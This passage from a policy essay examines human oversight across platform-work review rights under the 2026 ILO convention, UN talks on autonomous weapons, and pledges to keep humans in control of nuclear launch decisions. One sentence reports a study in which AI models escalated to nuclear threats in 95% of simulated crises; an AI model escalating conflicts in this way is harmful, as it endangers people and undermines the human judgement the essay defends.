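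De Stefano's interpretation fits the word "review" better, and it is close to what the experiments on human overseers suggest a reviewer needs. But he concedes that there is little negotiating history to support any reading. The employers' and workers' spokespersons settled Articles 14, 15 and 17 in closed-door talks before the committee's chair, and governments had fewer chances to put their views on record. If the two sides agreed on a phrase because each could read it differently, the records will not show which reading is correct.

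The convention also limits review to certain decisions. Bot Populi notes that task allocation, pricing and ranking may not qualify. If the app had stopped sending the courier orders without closing the account, the courier could ask for an explanation but might not get a review. De Stefano argues that "suspension" in Article 17 can include blocking a worker's access to tasks. If the same reading applied to Article 15, it would cover the courier, but a platform would surely contest that reading.

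The treaty also leaves a gap for decisions that mix software and human judgement. Article 15 covers decisions "generated by" an automated system, so a platform might argue that it no longer applies once an employee has clicked to confirm. The word "solely" creates a similar loophole in the GDPR. The AI convention's phrase "substantially informed" would have been safer.

Bot Populi also doubts whether self-employed workers can use Article 15 at all, because the article applies "taking into account the classification of status in employment". De Stefano has the better argument, because the convention defines a platform worker regardless of employment status and covers all such workers unless it specifies otherwise. A state may therefore adapt the procedure for the self-employed but should not deny it to them. It can, however, exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers that raise special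 problems of a substantial nature. The ITUC's political director sees a risk in these exclusions, though a state that uses them must consult unions and employers and justify its choice to the ILO.

### The same software outside the platforms

The convention does not protect a supermarket employee whose shifts are set by similar software. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites a 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries, which found that such software is already common in ordinary workplaces. In the United States, 90% of the managers worked at firms that used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, compared with an average of 79% in the European countries surveyed. Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used these tools had at least one concern about the tools' trustworthiness.

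The article, on a labour law blog, argues that workers need an explanation and a review because the software has power over their livelihoods, whether or not their employer is a platform. It proposes treating the convention as a benchmark for other workplaces. Courts and legislatures have used ILO conventions this way before, even where they were not binding. The ILO's 2011 convention on domestic workers, for example, covered violence and harassment before a broader ILO convention did in 2019.

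However, eight years is a long wait, and there are reasons not to copy the rules unchanged. The article accepts that existing ways to appeal may justify different rules for different workplaces. An employee with a manager, a union representative and a law against unfair dismissal may have less need of a new right to human review than a courier who can only message a chatbot. But many employees have none of these protections, and it is hard to defend treating them differently from platform workers.

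Supporters of the compromise answer most of these criticisms by describing the convention as a minimum. Under the ILO's constitution, a convention cannot reduce better protection that workers already have, and countries remain free to go further. The International Organisation of Employers welcomed the text for a different reason. Its secretary-general, Roberto Suárez Santos, said it respected national legal systems and let each country determine employment status by its own criteria. Both sides can accept the flexible text for now, but they expect governments to use that flexibility in opposite ways.

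### Why the negotiations took about three years

The ILO's governing body put platform work on the conference agenda in March 2023, and the conference adopted the convention 39 months later. That was quick for an organisation in which employers and unions both vote, although the ILO had published its first paper on the subject, by De Stefano, in 2016. An earlier attempt, an ILO meeting of experts on platform work in October 2022, had ended without conclusions amid strong employer opposition and a late-night walkout, according to OnLabor, a labour law blog.

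The decision rule probably made the biggest difference. In June 2025 the employers still opposed a binding convention with a Recommendation, as did representatives of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and India, according to People's Democracy's *Multi Polarity Underpins the ILC Meeting*, an article in an Indian communist party newspaper. Under a consensus rule, any of those governments could have stopped the project. Instead, the supporters won a vote by 1,480 to 1,064, as CICOPA's *Is this a giant leap in the making* reports. (The totals are so large because ILO committees weight votes to give governments, employers and workers equal power.)

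After losing that vote, the employers had a reason to bargain over the content. Unions had feared this stage, and the European Trade Union Confederation warned during the negotiations that a less detailed text must not ignore the specific problems of platform work (ETUC 2025). The employers did win substantial concessions. The convention does not presume that platform workers are employees (Mondaq, *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work*), and it protects trade secrets. Only about 58% of the weighted votes had favoured a binding convention in 2025, but 98% of the delegates who voted for or against the final text supported it, partly because it was vague.

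The timetable also helped the negotiators reach agreement. The ILO normally discusses a new convention at two successive annual conferences, with questionnaires and drafts in between, so they knew they had until June 2026. They approved the text on the night of 11 June, after two weeks of adversarial talks and with supporters worried about missing the deadline, according to Asian Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*. Finishing on time meant, among other compromises, leaving the Recommendation unfinished.

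Governments also risked little by voting yes, because the vote did not oblige them to ratify. The National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) expects ratification to be uneven. Brazil's delegate praised the convention for what it would do for two million Brazilian workers. If Brazil has not ratified it by 2028, the large majority in Geneva will look much less impressive.

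Human review was dropped from the AI convention even though negotiations took only about two years, so speed alone does not explain why it survived in the labour treaty. Civil society groups could only observe the AI convention talks. At the ILO, much of the key bargaining was private, but workers had a spokesperson in the room and could vote on the treaty. People who claim disability benefits have no comparable organisation with a vote on treaties about the software that assesses them.

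## The talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on an international instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. The EU's AI Act leaves the military use of AI to international law, and these talks are the main attempt to write that law.

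The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other weapons. Supporters of a binding labour treaty could outvote its opponents at the ILO, but the CCW decides by consensus, so each of its 128 parties has a veto, including the countries that build the most advanced weapons.

### Control without approving each strike

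Many military drones are not autonomous weapons. The operator of a remotely operated drone can make every decision about targets, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explains. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, and so controls it mostly before launch, through limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The CCW's expert group recommended limits of this kind in 2023.

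Suppose an officer launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it detects a target and then dives into it. The software responds only to signals from one type of air-defence radar. The munition can search ten square kilometres for two hours, and it has one warhead, so it can attack only once.

The officer never approves the strike itself, but can ask before launch whether civilian equipment in the area emits a similar signal, and who lives near the places where the enemy might put a radar. These questions have usable answers because the area is small and the time is short.

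An example with invented numbers shows how much the limits on area and time matter. The mission covers ten square kilometres for two hours, or 20 square-kilometre-hours. Suppose a civilian vehicle with a similar radar appears at random, on average once every 1,000 square-kilometre-hours. The chance of at least one appearing during the mission is about 2%. If the officer allowed the munition to search 100 square kilometres for 24 hours, the chance would be about 91%.

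The limits do not remove every danger. An hour after launch, the enemy might park the radar beside a hospital, and the munition would detect the radar's signal but not the hospital. A radio link would let the officer call the munition off, unless the enemy jammed the link.

In another hypothetical case, the area, time and warhead are the same, but the targets are enemy fighters, whom the software identifies by camera. The area contains 20 fighters and 200 civilians, and the software flags 95% of the fighters but also 5% of the civilians. It therefore flags 19 fighters and 10 civilians, so about a third of its possible targets are civilians. If the area contained a village of 2,000 civilians, the software would flag 100 of them, and about five in six of its possible targets would be civilians.

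Better cameras would improve these figures but would not solve the whole problem. An air-defence radar is a military object wherever it stands, but whether it is lawful to attack a person depends on what that person is doing. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and an officer cannot know two hours before an attack who will have surrendered.

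The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. Its August working paper (ICRC, 2026) also recommends that other autonomous weapons be used only against objects that are military "by nature". This would include a military radar but not a bridge, which becomes a military target only because of how an army uses it.

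### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British advocacy group, proposed in 2013 that states require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase spread quickly, partly because governments could support it without agreeing on what it meant. Under this standard, an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not have enough control, but it is unclear whether the officer who launched the radar munition did.

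China has used the phrase "meaningful human control" for years. Beijing holds that autonomous weapons must stay under such control to comply with humanitarian law, according to *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, from the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US military academy at West Point. But in 2018 China said it would ban only weapons that met a narrow definition, which included being impossible to switch off once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict them.

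The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains that the United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control". Pentagon policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the expert group, the US government argued that an operator could have full control over a weapon yet use almost no judgement, approving every strike by reflex. The same criticism applies to the welfare caseworker with thirty seconds per file. The US argument is a good one against relying on control alone, but it does not show that judgement before launch is enough.

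By 2025 the talks had turned to whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control earlier and indirectly. The chair of the expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put this question to governments, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allowed for both kinds of control.

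### Prohibit some weapons and regulate others

Most supporters of new rules propose a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully or control adequately, and regulate the rest with limits like those on the radar munition. The ICRC recommended this approach in 2021, and drafts have usually followed it since.

The main dispute is over what to prohibit. The December draft included a ban on using autonomous weapons to target civilians, which humanitarian law already forbids with any weapon. The ICRC would also ban all autonomous weapons that target people. Its version would make the munition that looked for fighters illegal, while the draft would let an army use it if the army could show that the software distinguished fighters from civilians well enough.

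This approach could also keep existing missile defences legal, although some people think any treaty would outlaw them. A ship's crew could still use a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, provided that they restricted it to missiles and to a short period of danger.

### What the experts agreed on 4 September

After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Delegates actually finished early the next day, having agreed to "stop the clock". The report contains elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the elements could go into a treaty or a set of guidelines.

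The agreed term for the human role is "control and human judgment", which the American and Turkish delegates both used when describing the text. The following week, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the report requires it in order to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Italy's delegate added that people can exercise it "directly or indirectly". These statements come from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* and its transcript of the group's last day. Both are automatic transcripts, not official records.

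The word order of the agreed term may matter, because "human" is attached only to "judgment" and not to "control". Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended during the final session that it be attached to both. As the term stands, a government could claim that software may provide the control if a person has judged the launch. That reading would be strained, since even Russia speaks of "human control", but lawyers have exploited smaller ambiguities.

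The phrase "directly or indirectly" matters more because it seems to allow the officer to set limits and launch the radar munition without approving its strike. That is sensible when the target is a radar, but the phrase does not distinguish between radars and people as targets.

The report also describes which weapons it covers. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained that whether a weapon fits the description depends on what it can do, not on what its makers designed it for. A weapon is covered if officers give it a class of targets and the software determines which objects to attack, but not if they have picked out a particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it. The radar munition would therefore be covered.

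The United States and Russia had parts of the draft removed. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final version drops references to ethics, to design and development, and to whether systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

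The loss of predictability is serious because indirect control depends on it. The officer's limits on the radar munition are useful only if it reliably ignores other signals and stays within its ten square kilometres. In den Bosch said the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects, which partly overlaps with predictability. But France said the elements still missing include limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Without such limits, a munition might enlarge its search area beyond the one the officer set.

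Shortly before the group adopted the report, Turkey put on record its view that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. An article from the Lieber Institute concludes that the report does little more than repeat existing humanitarian law. The US delegate, by contrast, praised the report's explanation of the human role as a critical advance.

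### What governments wanted next

The report left the next step to the Review Conference, which the CCW's parties hold every five years. The table shows what some parties asked for in September, in the words of their delegates or UN interpreters.

| Government | Preferred next step | In its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiate a binding protocol | "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues" |
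| China | A mandate that everyone accepts | "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" |
| India | More deliberation | "Stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided" |
| Russia | More discussion, no new restrictions | methods of control "should be left up to states to decide" |
| Turkey | A non-binding framework | the work should not be "a step towards" a binding instrument |
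| United States | Several more years of expert work | "a multi-year mandate with more annual sessions" |

Russia was the most firmly opposed to additional restrictions. Its delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for them and said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia agrees that humans should control these weapons, but if each state decides how, no state can say that another has failed to.

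The US delegate spoke more constructively, asking for subgroups of specialists and exchanges about national practice. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that, in private, the US formally approached at least six countries through diplomatic channels to ask them to support its position on the draft. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that this position had hardened over the previous six months and that the US preferred something closer to guidelines.

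By then, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC counts 163 states that support that call. At least 35 of them must be outside the CCW, so they had no say in its decisions in Geneva. A General Assembly resolution of this kind does not bind the states that vote for it, so voting for one commits a state to less than agreeing to negotiate does.

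### The November Review Conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went to Geneva with a proposal to start negotiations. They wanted a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a treaty by the end of 2026, and the ICRC and Pope Leo also urged governments to act.

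The conference opened on 16 November with an argument about who could attend. Russia demanded limits on the participation of the EU and non-governmental organisations, and accused the EU of politicising the talks, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure later forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the Americans were looking for a text that everyone could accept. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair because several countries outside the convention had been excluded from the negotiations.

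Around 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty. The European position is less clear. The Guardian reported that France, Germany and the United Kingdom preferred a non-binding agreement, but that European and NATO states were also willing to support a new protocol. France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate but recognised that others could not. Perhaps these governments would join a treaty that the United States also accepted, but would not oppose the United States to get one.

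Delegates spent the final night arguing over a few words and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Some delegations refused to accept the verb "negotiate". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said that participants settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The mandate in the English text is "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument.

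In 2027 and 2028 the expert group will work on the instrument, which is to cover how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. In 2028 the group is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The parties must agree on that by consensus too, so Russia or the United States can again refuse what it refused in 2026.

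Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. Anews reports that she told reporters the possibility of a binding instrument "is still open". She was disappointed that the procedural disputes had left no time to review how well states were following the convention's existing rules.

The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate and said that "an opportunity has been missed". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that governments could negotiate a treaty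 within 15 months. The United States had proposed taking five years to work out a mandate.

Nakamitsu is right that the decision is progress on paper. In 2021 the parties agreed only to let the experts continue, with no concrete goal (Anews, *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots*, 2021). They now have an agreed description of the weapons, a set of elements and a deadline. But the campaigners have the better case on the main question, because nothing that happened in Geneva made the opponents more likely to accept a binding rule.

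### The military case against a ban

Armies have practical reasons to want weapons that work without an operator. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. If software can finish the attack after the link fails, jamming no longer protects the target. This is an immediate concern in Ukraine, where operators increasingly give tasks to groups of drones instead of piloting each one, according to RBC-Ukraine. Ukrainian manufacturers still expect a person to decide whether to strike.

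Speed is the other practical reason. A missile that travels at 700 metres a second and appears 25 kilometres from a ship will arrive in about 36 seconds. If ten such missiles arrive together and an officer needs five seconds to approve each interception, the approvals alone take 50 seconds. Under a rule that a person must approve every shot, some of the missiles would reach the ship before the officer could approve intercepting them.

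Opponents of a ban also argue that autonomous weapons could spare civilians, because software does not panic or take revenge, and a munition that searches for one radar signal may do less damage than an artillery barrage on the same area. They add that humanitarian law already requires every attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. They therefore think a new treaty would add little for armies that obey the law and would not restrain those that ignore it.

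Supporters of a treaty can accept the argument about speed, because the two-part approach would let ships keep their missile defences. They can also accept that a precise weapon may be better than a crude one. But an army can show that a weapon is precise only by testing how predictably it behaves, and the United States and Russia had predictability, among other things, taken out of the September text. Their claims about accuracy are hard to trust because they will not agree to prove them.

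The claim that existing law is sufficient has a similar weakness, because humanitarian law prohibits indiscriminate attacks but does not specify how long an autonomous weapon may search or how large an area it may cover. Austria warned in September of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". One army might limit a munition's search to two hours and another to two days, and both could sincerely claim to obey the law.

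The argument about jamming is the hardest to answer. Front-line drones often hunt individual soldiers, and jamming is one of the main defences against them. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would therefore forbid autonomy where some armies want it most. A government under invasion would be giving up a weapon that could save its own soldiers, so it would want strong evidence that the invader was giving it up too. Verifying compliance is especially difficult because a software update could turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one.

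Even a strict treaty would leave out much of the military use of AI. The Guardian cites investigative reports that the US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If a person approves each strike, the weapons are not autonomous in the sense used in Geneva, so the treaty would not apply, however brief the review. If 100 officers shared the work, they would have six minutes for each decision. Ten officers would have 36 seconds, about as long as the hurried caseworker spends on a benefit claim.

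### Blinding lasers: a ban inside the convention

The CCW has produced a ban by consensus before. In October 1995 its parties adopted a protocol that prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. It entered into force in 1998, and Russia, China and eventually the United States joined. No army is known to have used such weapons systematically since.

Circumstances favoured a ban on blinding lasers. The weapons were close to deployment, and a Chinese company was already marketing one, but no army depended on them. The United States dropped its opposition to a ban shortly before the conference. The protocol was also narrow. It left armies free to use lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even if the lasers sometimes damaged eyesight by accident.

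The 1995 ban on blinding lasers suggests that major powers will accept a ban on a weapon they do not need, particularly if it leaves similar and more useful technology alone. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise start by asking for a narrow ban on weapons that target people. But these weapons look more useful to generals in 2026 than blinding lasers did in 1995. Activists say that armed forces in some conflict zones have already used drones that can strike without an operator, though not yet widely.

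### Landmines: a ban outside it

States negotiated the ban on landmines, by contrast, outside the CCW. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but could not agree to ban them. That October, Canada invited willing governments to write a ban and sign it by the end of the following year. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join.

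For about 25 years, this looked like a success. More than 160 states joined and destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty also seems to have influenced some countries that never joined. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, although it had banned their export before the treaty.

Facing a serious military threat from neighbouring Russia, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the mine ban treaty. They argued that they needed mines while Russia used them freely. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, which the treaty does not allow to withdraw during a war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. The United States had begun supplying Ukraine with mines in 2024.

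Diplomats had raised much the same objection to a separate treaty on autonomous weapons in 2021, warning that a ban would be of little use if only countries that did not make the weapons joined it. The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty partly support this objection, but most members have stayed, and the mines that governments have destroyed cannot injure anyone. A ban on autonomous weapons would have less lasting benefit, because a state that left the treaty could reinstall software far more quickly than it could rebuild a stockpile of mines.

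### Whether to leave the consensus forum

Some observers and former military officers now recommend negotiating outside the convention. Negotiators could move to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a treaty text, or start a separate process, as Canada did. A new treaty could ban autonomous weapons that target people and set firm limits on the rest, without Russian or American amendments.

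But it would not bind Russia or the United States, and even some supporters of negotiations dislike the idea. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate, but its delegate warned in September that spreading the talks over several forums would deepen divisions. Ukraine may be a particular problem. The Guardian lists it among the states willing to support a new protocol under the CCW, which could not be adopted without Russia's approval. Ukraine would have much less reason to join a treaty that restricted its drones but not Russia's.

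Supporters of binding rules may gain more by threatening to leave the CCW talks than by leaving them. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing autonomous weapons anywhere else would be "counterproductive", India warned against "parallel" mandates, and the United States wanted to keep the dialogue within the CCW. These governments care where the talks happen, probably because each has a veto there. Supporters could use 2027 and 2028 to draft their own treaty, line up states to sign it, and announce that they will open it for signature if the expert group fails to recommend binding rules. That would give those governments a reason to compromise, which they did not have in November.

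## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary contained the same point. The leaders of the two strongest AI powers have not jointly endorsed, in writing, human control over any other decision.

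Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Governments still have no binding rule on autonomous weapons after more than a decade of talks. Biden and Xi were able to agree on a single sentence about nuclear weapons, but it commits the two countries to very little.

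### What the nuclear powers have promised

The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise two years earlier, in a working paper for a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (these three, Russia and China) and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. In the paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), the three governments say they will "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons.

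The paper doesn't mention AI and describes human control as "long-standing policy". The three governments offered it as one of several measures for the conference to endorse, but Russia blocked the final document, so it remained a statement by three governments. The paper also commits them to procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. This may matter as much as the better-known promise of human control, because a president with one minute to decide can exercise little judgment.

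Russia has made a vaguer commitment. In its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, it said that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", according to an unofficial translation in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In an earlier comment to the UN, Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition.

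India said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control, and Pakistan has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. The Arms Control Association lists no such commitment from Israel or North Korea. Under North Korea's 2022 nuclear law, its forces will strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system, though this may describe standing orders to officers rather than software.

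### From warning to launch

The decision to launch comes late in a chain of events. In the American system, satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later. Officers assess whether the signals are real, how many missiles there are and where they are heading. Commanders then advise the president and present options prepared in advance. The president alone decides. If the president orders a strike, the military transmits a coded order to the crews, who check that it is authentic before they launch.

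A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive in less than half that time. AI could help at any step, and the two pledges cover different parts of the chain:

| Step | Possible use of AI | 2022 promise | 2024 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Spot missiles in satellite and radar data | Probably covered, as "informing" | Not covered |
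| Assessment | Estimate the chance that an attack is real | Probably covered, as "informing" | Not covered |
| Advice | Compare responses and predict the enemy's reaction | Probably covered, as "informing" | Not covered |
| Decision | Choose whether to launch | Covered by implication | Covered |
| Transmission | Send and authenticate the order | Covered, as "executing" | Not clearly covered |

The first three entries for 2022 read "probably" because the promise applies only to "critical" actions, and the three governments have not said which actions are critical. Neither text bans AI from any step. An officer who reads a warning on a screen and passes it on is involved in the process, even if the officer cannot check the warning.

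### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

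Petrov reported a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellite warning. He later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles and didn't trust the new warning system. Ground radars had not confirmed the launch either.

The small number of missiles was strong evidence of a false alarm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night is one in 100,000, and the system would detect it 99% of the time but also gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack is only about 1%. If one in 50 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the chance falls to about one in 2,500.

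In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given night might be one in 1,000. By the same reasoning, the chance that a warning is real would then be about 4%, which is high enough to frighten a government. Petrov's kind of judgement is therefore hardest to rely on in a severe crisis, when it is most needed.

Petrov used knowledge that was not in the satellite data. A person can notice that a situation makes no sense even without a rule that covers it. Programmers could have written a rule to treat reports of small attacks as suspect, but they would have had to think of it beforehand, and an enemy who learned of it could have exploited it.

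Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have dismissed the alarm anyway, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war. He also admitted that he had not been certain the alarm was false. He thought that another officer on the same shift might have reported it as real, in which case human oversight would not have caught the error.

### When software briefs the president

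A future warning system might combine satellite images, radar tracks and intelligence reports into a single figure. The officer on duty would see "probability of attack: 94%" but not that the system had counted only five missiles, the fact that made Petrov suspicious. Even an officer with judgement as good as Petrov's would lack that reason to doubt the warning, and automation bias would make a challenge even less likely.

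Advice from software could influence the president just as much. If software reduces forty possible responses to three, it has ruled out 37 before the president sees them. The president still formally decides, so both governments could truthfully say they had kept the promise made in Lima. European judges faced a similar problem in the SCHUFA case, where they treated a credit score as the decision because the bank nearly always followed it.

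AI could also make separate warnings less independent. Suppose satellites and radars each give a false sign of attack on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will do so on the same day about once every 2,700 years. But if one AI model interprets both sets of data, and a flaw makes it misread both on one day in 10,000, a double false alarm will occur about every 27 years. The officer would see two sources agree and would have no reason to suspect a shared mistake.

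Some evidence suggests that current models would be poor advisers. Researchers at King's College London found that AI models resorted to nuclear threats or escalation in 95% of simulated crises, according to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* (2026), an article on the Russian news site Pravda.Ru. The result is a reason for caution, but a model that a military has built and tested to give advice may behave differently from a general-purpose model playing a war game.

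Faster software could also give leaders more time to decide. If warning and assessment take ten minutes of a missile's 30-minute flight and carrying out an order takes five, the president has 15 minutes to decide. Software that cut warning and assessment to four minutes would give the president 21. Leaders might not use the extra time to think, however, because advisers may press for a quick decision when the software rates its answer as highly certain.

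### The General Assembly asks for more

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly tried to extend human control to the whole chain of nuclear command, control and communications. Its resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), "demands" human control and oversight of these systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons" and explaining how the states will put this into practice.

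The resolution also warns that AI could distort leaders' view of a crisis and shorten the time to respond, and that malfunctions, intrusions or false outputs could lead to accidental use of nuclear weapons.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The opponents included six nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that all the nuclear-armed states either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

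Nine states voted against resolution 80/23, even though it was non-binding. They included Britain and France, whose own 2022 promise the text quoted. The two countries may have objected less to human control than to other states making demands about their nuclear systems. The United States repeated its objection to centralised international control when it opposed a companion resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

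### What Trump and Xi have reaffirmed

The nuclear powers had a chance to turn their separate statements into a shared one at the NPT conference in April and May 2026. *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reports that the conference ended without consensus on a final document. The parties therefore adopted nothing jointly on AI.

The Trump administration reaffirmed the American position in its national report to the conference, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The wording is almost the same as in the Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy and covers more of the process than the Biden-Xi statement. China's most recent written commitment is more general. In a November 2025 white paper, China said that humans must take "ultimate responsibility"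 and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control.

The United States and China have come close to a new joint statement. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that after Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the Chinese summary said that "AI must be kept under human control". Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Pravda.Ru relayed a South China Morning Post report that China, Russia and the United States were seeking a pledge on human control of nuclear decisions.

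Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the full text of the declaration issued by the three presidents, contains no pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The presidents repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they don't mention AI.

The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that would cover far more than nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him as saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements from the talks includes this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control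 AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks, which says only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

### Why this promise was easy to make

A president who let software launch nuclear weapons would give up the most important power of the office and risk starting a war through a malfunction. Keeping that power is in the president's interest whatever the rival does, so a pledge to do so would hold without penalties, unlike restraint in the two-state game. Each state also wants its rival to keep humans in control, because an accidental launch by either could destroy both.

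Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that there might be more potential for cooperation on AI in the nuclear domain than in other areas of AI or nuclear policy. Traditional nuclear diplomacy is a weak standard for comparison, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 with no successor.

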